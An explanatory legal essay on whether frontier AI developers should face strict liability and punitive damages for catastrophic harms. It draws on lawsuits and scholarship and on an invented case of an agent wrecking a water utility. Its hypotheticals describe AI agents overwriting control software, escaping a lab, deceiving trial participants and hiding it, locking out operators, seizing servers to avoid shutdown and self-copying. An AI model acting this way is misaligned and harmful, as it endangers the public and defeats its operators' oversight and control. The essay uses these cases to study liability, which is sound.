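# Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Catastrophic AI Harms

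## What can victims of an AI disaster claim under existing law?

Some legal scholars and legislators in the United States want the companies that build the most powerful AI models to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning they would have to pay even if nobody could prove they were careless. Some also want courts to award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter, in smaller AI accidents, so that a company pays something for the risk of a disaster whose damages it could never afford. Both ideas would change tort law, which lets injured people sue for money over civil wrongs. Tort law is unusually important here because so few other rules apply. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes the regulation of these models before their release as "anemic" and writes that, until that changes,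 they will largely be governed by tort law.

In a hypothetical case, a water utility that serves 600,000 people hires a software firm to automate its pumps and chlorine dosing. The firm installs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on other computer systems without a person approving each step. The agent runs on a model from a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. One night, acting on a standing instruction to cut electricity costs, the agent shuts down two treatment plants and overwrites their control software. Staff take eleven days to restore the supply. Thirty people die, thousands fall ill, and several thousand businesses close until the water is back.

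The victims could sue the utility, the software firm, the developer or all three. This section follows the claim against the developer because the reformers' proposals concern the developer. It would be a civil case, brought by the victims themselves as plaintiffs. They would win if they showed that their account is more likely true than not.

### Suing for negligence

Most lawyers would start with negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiffs must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that they suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate.

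Duty should be the easiest element of a negligence claim for the families of the dead to establish. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it might foreseeably hurt, although the developer would reply that other companies chose to put its model in charge of a water plant. A restaurant owner who lost eleven days of business has a weaker claim, because courts in most states do not allow negligence plaintiffs to recover purely financial losses from a defendant with whom they had no prior relationship. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty to economic and emotional injury where a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The water agent's behavior arguably did, since a person who wrecked a utility's control software would be committing a crime.

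Breach is harder to prove, because the families have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, mostly from the company's internal documents and expert testimony. It helps if the company took the missing precaution elsewhere. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, make that argument in a wrongful death suit against ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. OpenAI's public rules for its models don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, and the parents contend that the company could have restricted prescription advice the same way. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says she used a model it has since withdrawn.

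The water families may find no clear evidence of carelessness if the developer ran every safety test its competitors run and the agent passed them all. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that reasonable care would require developers only to adopt well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that stay safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability. If he is right, a developer can take all the care a court would demand and still release a dangerous agent.

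Ramakrishnan thinks courts can narrow this problem without abandoning negligence. Products liability already has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. He proposes a similar rule for negligence. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiffs could reach the jury without further evidence of breach. This would probably help the water families, but the jury could still find that the developer had been careful.

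They must also prove that the developer's carelessness was a but-for cause of the outage, meaning that the outage would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer skipped a test, the families need to show that the test would have exposed the fault.

### Suing over a defective product

Products liability would let the families sue over a defect in the model itself. Makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. If a bottle leaves the factory with a crack, its manufacturer is liable for the resulting harm however careful it was. A design defect affects every unit, and courts look for one either by asking whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect or by comparing it with a reasonable alternative design. Although this liability is called strict, courts in design and warning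 cases often come close to asking whether the maker was careless, and the plaintiff must prove a defect in every case.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Products liability law developed around physical goods, whereas a model is a large file of numbers that most customers use over the internet, and its output is often text. Courts have long excluded ideas from products liability. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the publisher of a mushroom guide after readers who relied on the book ate poisonous mushrooms.

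*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question for chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a deep attachment to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and rejected the companies' argument that constitutional free speech protections barred it, as The Straits Times reported in *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot*. Her order treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

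The order has limited force as a precedent. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The parties then settled, so neither a jury nor an appeals court examined the point. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

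A California trial judge had reached the opposite result in the state's litigation over social media and young users. According to the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), the judge threw out the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim against all the defendants go ahead. Other courts are free to disagree with either judge.

The water families have an advantage over Garcia because their complaint concerns pumps and control software, which weakens the objection that the harm came from speech. But the software firm got the model through a private contract, which makes their claim harder. Ramakrishnan lists private access among the situations that test the limits of products liability, along with open-source release and a developer's use of a model inside its own company. On that view, if a developer's unreleased model escaped from its offices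 and did the same damage, the victims might have no product to sue over.

Congress could create a federal product liability claim against the developers and deployers of AI systems by passing the AI LEAD Act, as the law firm Leake & Andersson explains in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

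### What the victims could collect

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's own losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings, pain, and losses from a relative's death. Courts can add punitive damages, but Weil notes that the long-standing rule requires malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove after an AI accident. The water families would need something like a memo showing that the developer's managers knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

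If the victims of the invented disaster prove losses of $60 billion and the developer and its insurers can raise $15 billion, the company goes bankrupt and each victim receives about 25 cents on the dollar. For preventing future disasters, the larger problem is that this limit weakens the developer's incentive to avoid them. A company that can lose at most $15 billion has the same amount at stake in a $60 billion disaster as in a $600 billion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on avoiding the larger one. Weil uses the term "uninsurable risk" for harm so great that an award would bankrupt the company or the legal system would no longer work.

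Far smaller claims can face the same obstacle. In October 2026, Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reported that Character.AI, the company Garcia sued, was bankrupt. The company had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but it also had serious trouble earning revenue.

Reformers therefore see two gaps in the existing law: victims must prove carelessness, and no company can pay for harm that exceeds its assets. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. Courts already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that stay very risky even when people do them with care, and the reformers would add the development of frontier AI. But a developer that cannot pay $60 billion in damages under existing law could not pay it under strict liability either. Weil therefore proposes collecting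 earlier, after a near miss, which is an accident that the company can pay for but that reveals the danger of a catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, and the money would go to the victims of the near miss. The thirty families in the water case would gain only if the prospect of such awards had made the developer more careful.

### The suits now in court

No American court has yet dealt with an AI disaster on that scale. Courts do face a growing number of suits over individual deaths and breakdowns, most of them against OpenAI. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the family of a California teenager filed in August 2025 after he killed himself following conversations with ChatGPT. The family pleads strict products liability, among other claims. It argues, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), that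 ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

*Raine* has since become part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve ChatGPT suits from several counties (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). He recommended San Francisco as the place to hear them and stayed them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The lawyers who requested it told the court that this was a new kind of mass litigation with very little appellate authority to guide it. The Wan family's suit joined the group in October.

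One of the twelve cases is closer to the water disaster because it involves the death of someone who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker with paranoid delusions, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in state court and Soelberg's is suing in federal court. Both say ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the two suits to proceed at the same time, as Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's behaviour caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same issue as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. He did not rule on whether OpenAI is liable for either death.

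The closest thing to a suit over mass harm concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them at a school, and injured 25 more, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over discussions of violence. It considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. The families suing OpenAI allege that several employees had recommended a report and that the company held back to protect its reputation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for the company's failure to alert the police.

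The families' claims are wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Thirty more plaintiffs have brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss them, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Much of the dispute is over whether a company that learns of a user's violent plans owes a duty to the strangers the user might attack. The water families would not need to win that argument, because in their case the agent itself did the damage.

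Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over its social media services.

### Who proposed what

Scholars were arguing for strict liability before today's chatbots existed. Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016 that a public agency certify AI systems as safe and that companies selling uncertified ones face strict liability. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued in 2019 that the makers of highly automated cars should pay for injuries the cars cause, regardless of fault. Ramakrishnan observes that most scholarship on AI liability concerned narrow systems, such as self-driving cars and medical devices, and largely opposed negligence liability.

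The debate over AI liability turned to catastrophic harm in 2024. Renee Henson argued in the *Temple Law Review* that courts should treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and hold developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Weil proposed combining strict liability with punitive damages for uninsurable risk, and his article on the scheme is due in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. In a shorter 2024 piece, he replied to Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that tort law should play a supporting role until proper regulation arrived. Weil wanted liability to play the central role and legislatures to write the rules early, because judges might move too slowly for companies to know what to expect. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offered legislators model bills on AI liability.

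Ramakrishnan's 2026 article is the fullest reply. He defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account of externalized benefits, the gains to society that developers are not paid for. He does not think any liability rule is enough. He argues that the prospect of being sued gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their own models, while the public currently depends on them to do both. He wants government or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

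## Is building frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

A court could hold a frontier developer liable without proof of carelessness, and without new legislation, by ruling that building frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity. The judge, not the jury, decides this, and the ruling concerns the activity as a whole, so later victims could rely on it. If the judge in the water case ruled that way, the thirty families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, but the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had tested the model carefully.

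### Reservoirs, dynamite and tigers

The doctrine began with a flooded coal mine in Lancashire, England. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and in 1860 its water broke through old mine shafts underneath and flooded the workings of his neighbor, Thomas Fletcher. The contractors had found the shafts and failed to seal them, but Rylands didn't know about them. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made him pay anyway. The judges reasoned that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. They limited the rule to unusual, or "non-natural", uses of land, and American law still has a similar limit.

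American courts apply the same idea to explosives. If flying rock damages a house, the blaster pays for the repairs however carefully he set the charge. Likewise, a tiger's owner pays if it bites a neighbor, even if the cage was well built. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses the examples of dynamite and tigers to argue that the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A blaster who hits a cyclist while driving to the site is liable only if he drove carelessly. By the same reasoning, a developer might be strictly liable when its model wrecks a water system but not when it gives someone bad advice about a rash.

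### The tests judges use

American judges usually take their test from the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. The ALI publishes Restatements, which summarize the case law and which state courts may adopt or ignore. Section 520 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

1. whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to other people or their property;
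2. how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care can remove the risk;
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Henson (2024) reports in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that most courts use this version. A judge does not have to find all six factors, but one alone is not enough for strict liability.

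The size of the possible harm favors the water families. The likelihood of such a disaster is disputed, but under the ALI's commentary, an activity can qualify as abnormally dangerous even if an accident is fairly unlikely, when the harm could be as great as that of a nuclear explosion. The plaintiffs would also point out, as Weil does, that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A judge could answer that the statement was about AI in general, while the lawsuit concerns one model.

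Training a model is a long computation in a data center, and it rarely endangers anyone outside while it runs. Most of the danger comes when people use the model. But developers use new models inside their own companies before releasing them, so a rule that covered only release would miss some harms. It would miss a case Ramakrishnan mentions, the first known one in which a misaligned model (one whose behavior departs from what its developer intended) escaped from a frontier company and caused mischief outside it.

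The place factor suits reservoirs better than software. Blasting may be safe in a quarry and dangerous in a city street, but a model in a Nevada data center can shut down a water plant in Ohio as easily as one next door. The value factor helps the developer, because the model that wrecked the water plants also writes software and helps doctors with diagnoses, and a judge would have to weigh those benefits against the danger.

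The ALI replaced the list with a shorter test in section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010). Under this test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not a matter of common usage. Place and value are no longer separate factors, which helps the plaintiffs in an AI case. But because the test assumes reasonable care by everyone involved, the developer would argue that a careful utility would never have let an agent overwrite its control software without an engineer's approval. If the judge agreed that such care would have removed the danger, the doctrine would not apply.

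### Whether care can remove the danger

Most courts first ask whether reasonable care can control the activity's risk, and the answer often decides the case. The best-known example is Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid, a chemical company, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a railroad tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people, and the railroad that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on a state-ordered cleanup. The railroad argued that shipping the chemical through a crowded city was abnormally dangerous, and the trial judge agreed.

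Posner's court reversed. He treated negligence as the ordinary rule and saw no need to depart from it where people can avoid accidents by being careful. The car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly, not because acrylonitrile corrodes tank cars, so proper care would have prevented the accident. The toxicity of the chemical did not change this, because abnormal danger is, in Posner's words, "a property not of substances, but of activities". He also considered whether the company should have sent the car around Chicago, but the rail network runs through big cities, and a longer route over worse track might have been more dangerous.

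A judge who followed Posner in the water case would set aside how frightening the model is and ask why the agent shut down the plants. If the developer saw the same behavior in testing and released the model anyway, or skipped a test that its competitors run, the accident would resemble the leaking tank car, and the families would have to sue in negligence. If the model passed every available test and nobody can explain, even afterward, why it failed, reasonable care would not have prevented the accident, and the families would have a real argument for strict liability.

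Plaintiffs would not need to show that no conceivable precaution could have worked. According to the ALI's commentary on section 520, the relevant risk is the one that remains after all reasonable precautions. Not releasing the model would have prevented the accident, but it is disputed whether negligence law covers the decision to release a model.

There is some evidence on how far care can reduce the risk. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic launched one powerful model in 2026 with safeguards that send some requests, in areas such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have also limited early access to some models to selected users. Measures like these lower the risk, but nobody has shown how much remains. The escaped model does not settle the question either, because a judge would want to know whether better containment would have prevented the escape.

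Courts have also sometimes imposed strict liability because the accident destroys the evidence. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from a truck in Washington state, and the fuel exploded and killed a 17-year-old driver. The state's supreme court imposed strict liability partly because such explosions leave a plaintiff little evidence of carelessness. An AI agent that overwrites the systems it damages could leave its victims in a similar position.

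### What Weil and Henson would include

The main case for treating frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous comes from Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a draft he has since retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil applies the two-part test in section 20 to the training and deployment of advanced AI systems. He readily concludes that this activity is not in common usage, because only a few companies have the computing power for frontier training. He expects the question of care to be controversial, but he thinks the evidence supports the view that reasonable care may leave a highly significant risk of catastrophe, because the problem of making AI systems safe is unsolved. That problem also underlies his criticism of negligence.

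Weil calls it a "substantial doctrinal innovation" to class any software project as abnormally dangerous, and he does not claim that judges would do so by applying the existing test mechanically. But when a critic wrote that even Weil thought it "super unlikely" that advanced AI would fit the legal definition, Weil objected. He believes courts should include it if the evidence of danger persuades them, and that this would be consistent with the doctrine's purpose. A plaintiff's lawyer can therefore use his work to argue for the classification, but not to estimate how likely courts are to adopt it.

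Weil sometimes ties the argument to the risk of human extinction, but Section 20 requires only a highly significant risk of physical harm. A model that could disable water plants might meet that standard without proof that it threatens humanity, and judges are far more used to evidence about water plants than about human extinction.

Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* contains a similar argument, based on blasting and nuclear waste. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older name for abnormally dangerous.)

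Henson instead applies the six factors to doctors' use of a program that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program chose white patients over sicker Black patients because it predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Henson finds that three factors favor strict liability: the degree of risk, the size of the harm and the failure of care to remove the danger. She would limit strict liability to physical injury and property damage, and she does not think all uses of AI qualify.

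Her example fits badly with *Indiana Harbor*. When the researchers reported the problem, the manufacturer worked with them to change what the program predicted, and the bias fell by 84 percent. Henson treats the remaining 16 percent as the risk that care cannot remove. A judge who followed Posner would more likely call the use of cost as a stand-in for illness a careless design choice, and Henson concedes that a court might find this harm foreseeable. She also changes defendants, since doctors carry on the dangerous activity but she wants the companies that design and distribute AI to pay for it.

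Henson is more persuasive about systems that their own makers cannot explain. In another study she describes, AI models could tell a patient's race from X-rays with high accuracy, and the radiologists and computer scientists who investigated could not work out how. A developer can hardly guard against behavior that nobody expects. Henson would therefore change the six-factor test for AI by dropping common usage and place and adding the inability to foresee harm even with reasonable care. A court could impose strict liability on the basis of that new factor alone.

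Henson's revision conflicts with section 20, which applies only to foreseeable risks. The ALI reasons that strict liability makes little sense for someone who could not have known the activity was dangerous. A developer could therefore escape liability under section 20 because the danger was unforeseeable, yet be held liable under Henson's test for the same reason. This conflict may matter less than it seems for frontier developers, because they have publicly warned of catastrophe in general, even though they cannot say which model will fail or how.

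*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes strict liability for every harm that AI causes, a position that neither Weil nor Henson holds. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation should each govern different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. Their approach leaves room for treating some frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, but does not specify which.

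### Sellers of dangerous things

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals could pass. But Ramakrishnan's objections would be a problem for the families even if the judge took the danger very seriously.

Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell or distribute dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court declined to extend it to a handgun maker because the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. The ALI's commentary on section 20 takes the same view of gun sales. In *Indiana Harbor*, Posner made the related point that a chemical manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity just because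 its product becomes dangerous when other people handle it.

A frontier developer looks much like a seller. In the water case, other companies built the agent and put it in charge of the pumps. Under the reasoning in *Burkett*, the developer would argue that if anyone carried on a dangerous activity, it was the utility.

The comparison is weaker when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, as many do. A gunmaker has no part in the shooting, whereas the developer's computers produce every command the water agent issues. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone can then download and run, is much closer to a seller. The comparison is also weaker because nobody misused the water agent, which did damage no one had asked for. *Burkett* would be a much bigger obstacle for someone whose relative died because a hacker used the model to attack a hospital.

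Weil distinguishes guns from AI on other grounds. He writes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are building safeguards against the misuse of their models. This argument works against him, because the better those safeguards work, the easier it is for a developer to claim that reasonable care removes the danger and that the doctrine therefore does not apply.

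### Common usage

Common usage is one of six factors under section 520, but under section 20 it rules out strict liability. The ALI explains that people tend to accept familiar risks and worry about new ones, and that the law should respect this. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but drivers are liable only for carelessness.

Weil says that frontier training is clearly not in common usage, "at least with current technology". Ramakrishnan thinks that qualification will soon matter, because the activity will become harder to call uncommon as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with highly dangerous capabilities. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that open-source models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

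More developers would not necessarily make the activity common. The ALI's commentary on section 20 treats blasting as uncommon because few people do it, even though construction companies regularly use explosives. Fifty companies training frontier models would also be a tiny share of the population. But the same commentary treats electric lines and gas mains as common, even where a single company runs them, because they reach most people's homes. A developer could make a stronger objection on that basis, since people use chatbots every day at home and at work.

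The answer depends heavily on how the judge describes the activity. Offering a chatbot to the public is already common, but training a model that can attack a water system is not, and the same company may do both with the same model. Posner's focus on the activity rather than the substance does not help much, because the disagreement is over what the activity is.

Henson points out that common usage has not always ruled out strict liability. Section 520A of the *Restatement (Second)* makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, even though flying was already common when the section was published in 1977, because people below cannot protect themselves from a falling plane. People whose water supply depends on an AI agent they have never heard of are in much the same position. But some courts have declined to follow section 520A, including Washington's supreme court in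 1987, so it is weak precedent. Henson also cites Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, who argues that the drafters of the first Restatement invented the requirement that an activity be uncommon in 1938 to avoid hindering common activities they considered important. Even if he is right, a trial judge in a state that has adopted the requirement must apply it.

### Three cyber capabilities

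A court might try to avoid these problems by imposing strict liability only for a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan accepts that some cases would be easy. Designing new pathogens without human help would plausibly count, while sending e-mail very efficiently would not. He doubts that courts could draw the line among capabilities in between, such as running a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure without human help, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws in simple code.

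The ability to run the attack is the easiest to class as dangerous. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that could kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars of damage this way. Few legitimate customers need that capability, and a single failure of the developer's safeguards could lead to disaster. It is the closest thing in AI to dynamite. The developer could still raise the objections about sellers and common usage, but the judge would have little trouble deciding how to class the capability.

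Building a model that can find flaws in simple code is clearly not abnormally dangerous. Programmers have used automated tools to find such flaws for decades, so the model gives attackers little that they did not already have.

Sophisticated code is the difficult case. Ramakrishnan quotes a claim by Anthropic that one of its 2026 models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. The companies that maintain this software can use such a list to repair it, but criminals can use it to break in. The danger depends on who gets access first and how long the repairs take. These circumstances of the release can change within months while the model stays the same. The three capabilities also overlap. A software firm that connects a flaw-finding model to tools for running code may have built most of an attacking agent.

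Ramakrishnan concludes that these capabilities differ only in how much risk they create and how much justification a release would need. Negligence law already weighs both factors, so he sees no reason to consider them under another doctrine. He is right about the middle example, because a judge who tried to classify it would end up asking whether the release had been reasonable.

His argument is weaker for the clear cases at either end, which stay clear even if one example in between is hard. Judges who apply section 520 already decide how much danger is too much. Weighing risk to define a category also doesn't turn the doctrine into negligence. Once a court has ruled that releasing a model with the attack capability is abnormally dangerous, later victims of such attacks do not have to prove that each release was careless, as they would in negligence.

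The water case shows another weakness of a rule about capabilities. The agent did not need to hack anything, because it already had access to the controls. A court that asked whether the model had an abnormally dangerous capability might well answer no, and the thirty families would then have to prove negligence. Weil's version, which defines the activity as training and deploying advanced systems with poorly understood goals, would suit them much better.

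### What a statute would change

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the rule about sellers and the requirement of uncommon usage are obstacles only for courts. A legislature can declare an activity abnormally dangerous by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a clause that would do so for a frontier developer's development, training and release of a frontier model. Because the legislature would already have decided the matter, a judge applying the clause would not have to ask whether the developer resembles a gunmaker, whether chatbots are like gas mains, or whether reasonable care could have removed the risk. The clause covers training and development as well as release, so it would also avoid the argument that a model that escaped before release was never part of the activity.

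A statute would still have to define what counts as a frontier model and as catastrophic harm. Courts could apply a threshold based on model size more easily than one based on kinds of hacking skill, but a smaller model with the same skills could fall below it. Declaring the activity abnormally dangerous by statute also would not answer Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a dangerous model is sometimes justified, for instance when it helps people defend software more than it helps them attack it. A developer sued for negligence could make that argument to the jury, but under the statute it would have to make it to the legislature before the bill passed.

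## How could punitive damages charge for disasters no company could pay for?

If a statute declared frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, the water families would not have to prove carelessness, but the developer would have no more money to pay them. Weil proposes punitive damages after a near miss, building on an older economic argument about wrongdoers who usually don't get caught.

### Making up for the spills nobody traces

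A factory that spills solvent into a river might do $1 million of damage with each spill, while investigators trace only one spill in four. If courts award compensation alone, the factory pays an average of $250,000 a spill, so its managers have no financial reason to spend $400,000 on preventing one. Economists usually recommend setting total damages at the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. For each traced spill, a court would then award $4 million, $1 million of it compensatory and $3 million punitive, and the factory would pay an average of the full $1 million a spill.

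Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, used this reasoning to decide when courts should award punitive damages at all. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily do so only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. They also mention taking away what people gain from malicious acts as a possible reason. American courts put more weight on how reprehensible the defendant was and how rich. Polinsky and Shavell also warn that punitive damages against a company often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible. That is less of a problem for Weil, who mainly wants the prospect of an award to change how much a developer spends on safety.

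### Charging the near miss

A developer whose model did $10 trillion of damage could hardly hide it, but would still avoid paying for most of it, because the company and its insurers can raise only $15 billion. This puts the developer in the same financial position as the factory. Multiplying the damages doesn't help, though, because the court couldn't collect even the original $10 trillion. Weil therefore proposes to "pull forward" the expected liability into cases where the company can pay.

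Weil's most frequent example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Honest recruitment goes badly, so the system deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the staff. The drug makes participants ill, and they sue. Weil counts this as a near miss because the system did something its operators did not want, and they could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way. A system with more ambitious goals might have hidden them until it could do far more harm.

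He supposes that 100 participants each lost $100,000, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which the jury divides among the participants, so each collects $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that a court should consider how much uninsurable risk the company created by using the system as it did, and how much precautions against this particular accident would also have reduced that risk. An accident would therefore not qualify for these punitive damages merely because an AI system caused it. A chatbot that misquotes an airline's refund policy would rate close to zero on both factors. An agent that scammed people to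 build up resources and took over the server it ran on before anyone could shut it down would clearly qualify.

### The formula

Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the total expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. For each disaster that the defendant's conduct might have caused, the court multiplies its probability by its cost, and then adds up the results.
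- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the same conduct that the defendant could pay for.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large risk.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the harms that the defendant could pay for.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2, because 10 percent is a fifth of 50 percent.

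An invented accident shows how the terms fit together. A year before the water disaster, another agent running on the same developer's model takes over a small town's pumping station and locks out the operators. Engineers regain control by evening, but the flood does $50 million of damage to a food factory, which sues the developer. The same fault in the model could have led an agent to disable water and power systems across the country. When the developer released the model, the chance of that happening was one in a million, and the damage would have been $10 trillion. That is roughly the cost of a million deaths at $10 million each, which is about the value American regulators use. N is the chance multiplied by the damage, or $10 million.

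If the developer paid only $10 million after the flood, it would pay far too little, because the flood was unlikely. Suppose the model had a 1 percent chance of causing a near miss, and any near miss would have cost $50 million. CT is then 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000. The factory's $50 million is 100 times as much, so the formula raises the charge from $10 million to $1 billion. As with the solvent spills, if an accident had a 1 percent chance of happening, the company must pay 100 times the expected cost of the risk when it happens, or it will not pay for the whole risk on average.

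The last step is to adjust for elasticity. Suppose precautions such as training the model never to lock out human operators would have halved the chance of such a flood and cut the risk of the national disaster by a quarter. EP is then 0.5, and if EA is 1, the factory's punitive award falls from $1 billion to $500 million.

The other half of the charge falls on other accidents. If EA is 1 and floods have an elasticity of 0.5, some other near misses must have an elasticity above 1. Half of all near misses might involve agents that copy themselves onto other companies' servers, with an elasticity of 1.5, and a victim of one of those would receive $1.5 billion. The developer then faces a 0.5 percent chance of paying $500 million and a 0.5 percent chance of paying $1.5 billion, for an expected cost of $10 million, which equals N. If floods were the only possible near miss, EP and EA would be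 equal and the factory would receive the full $1 billion.

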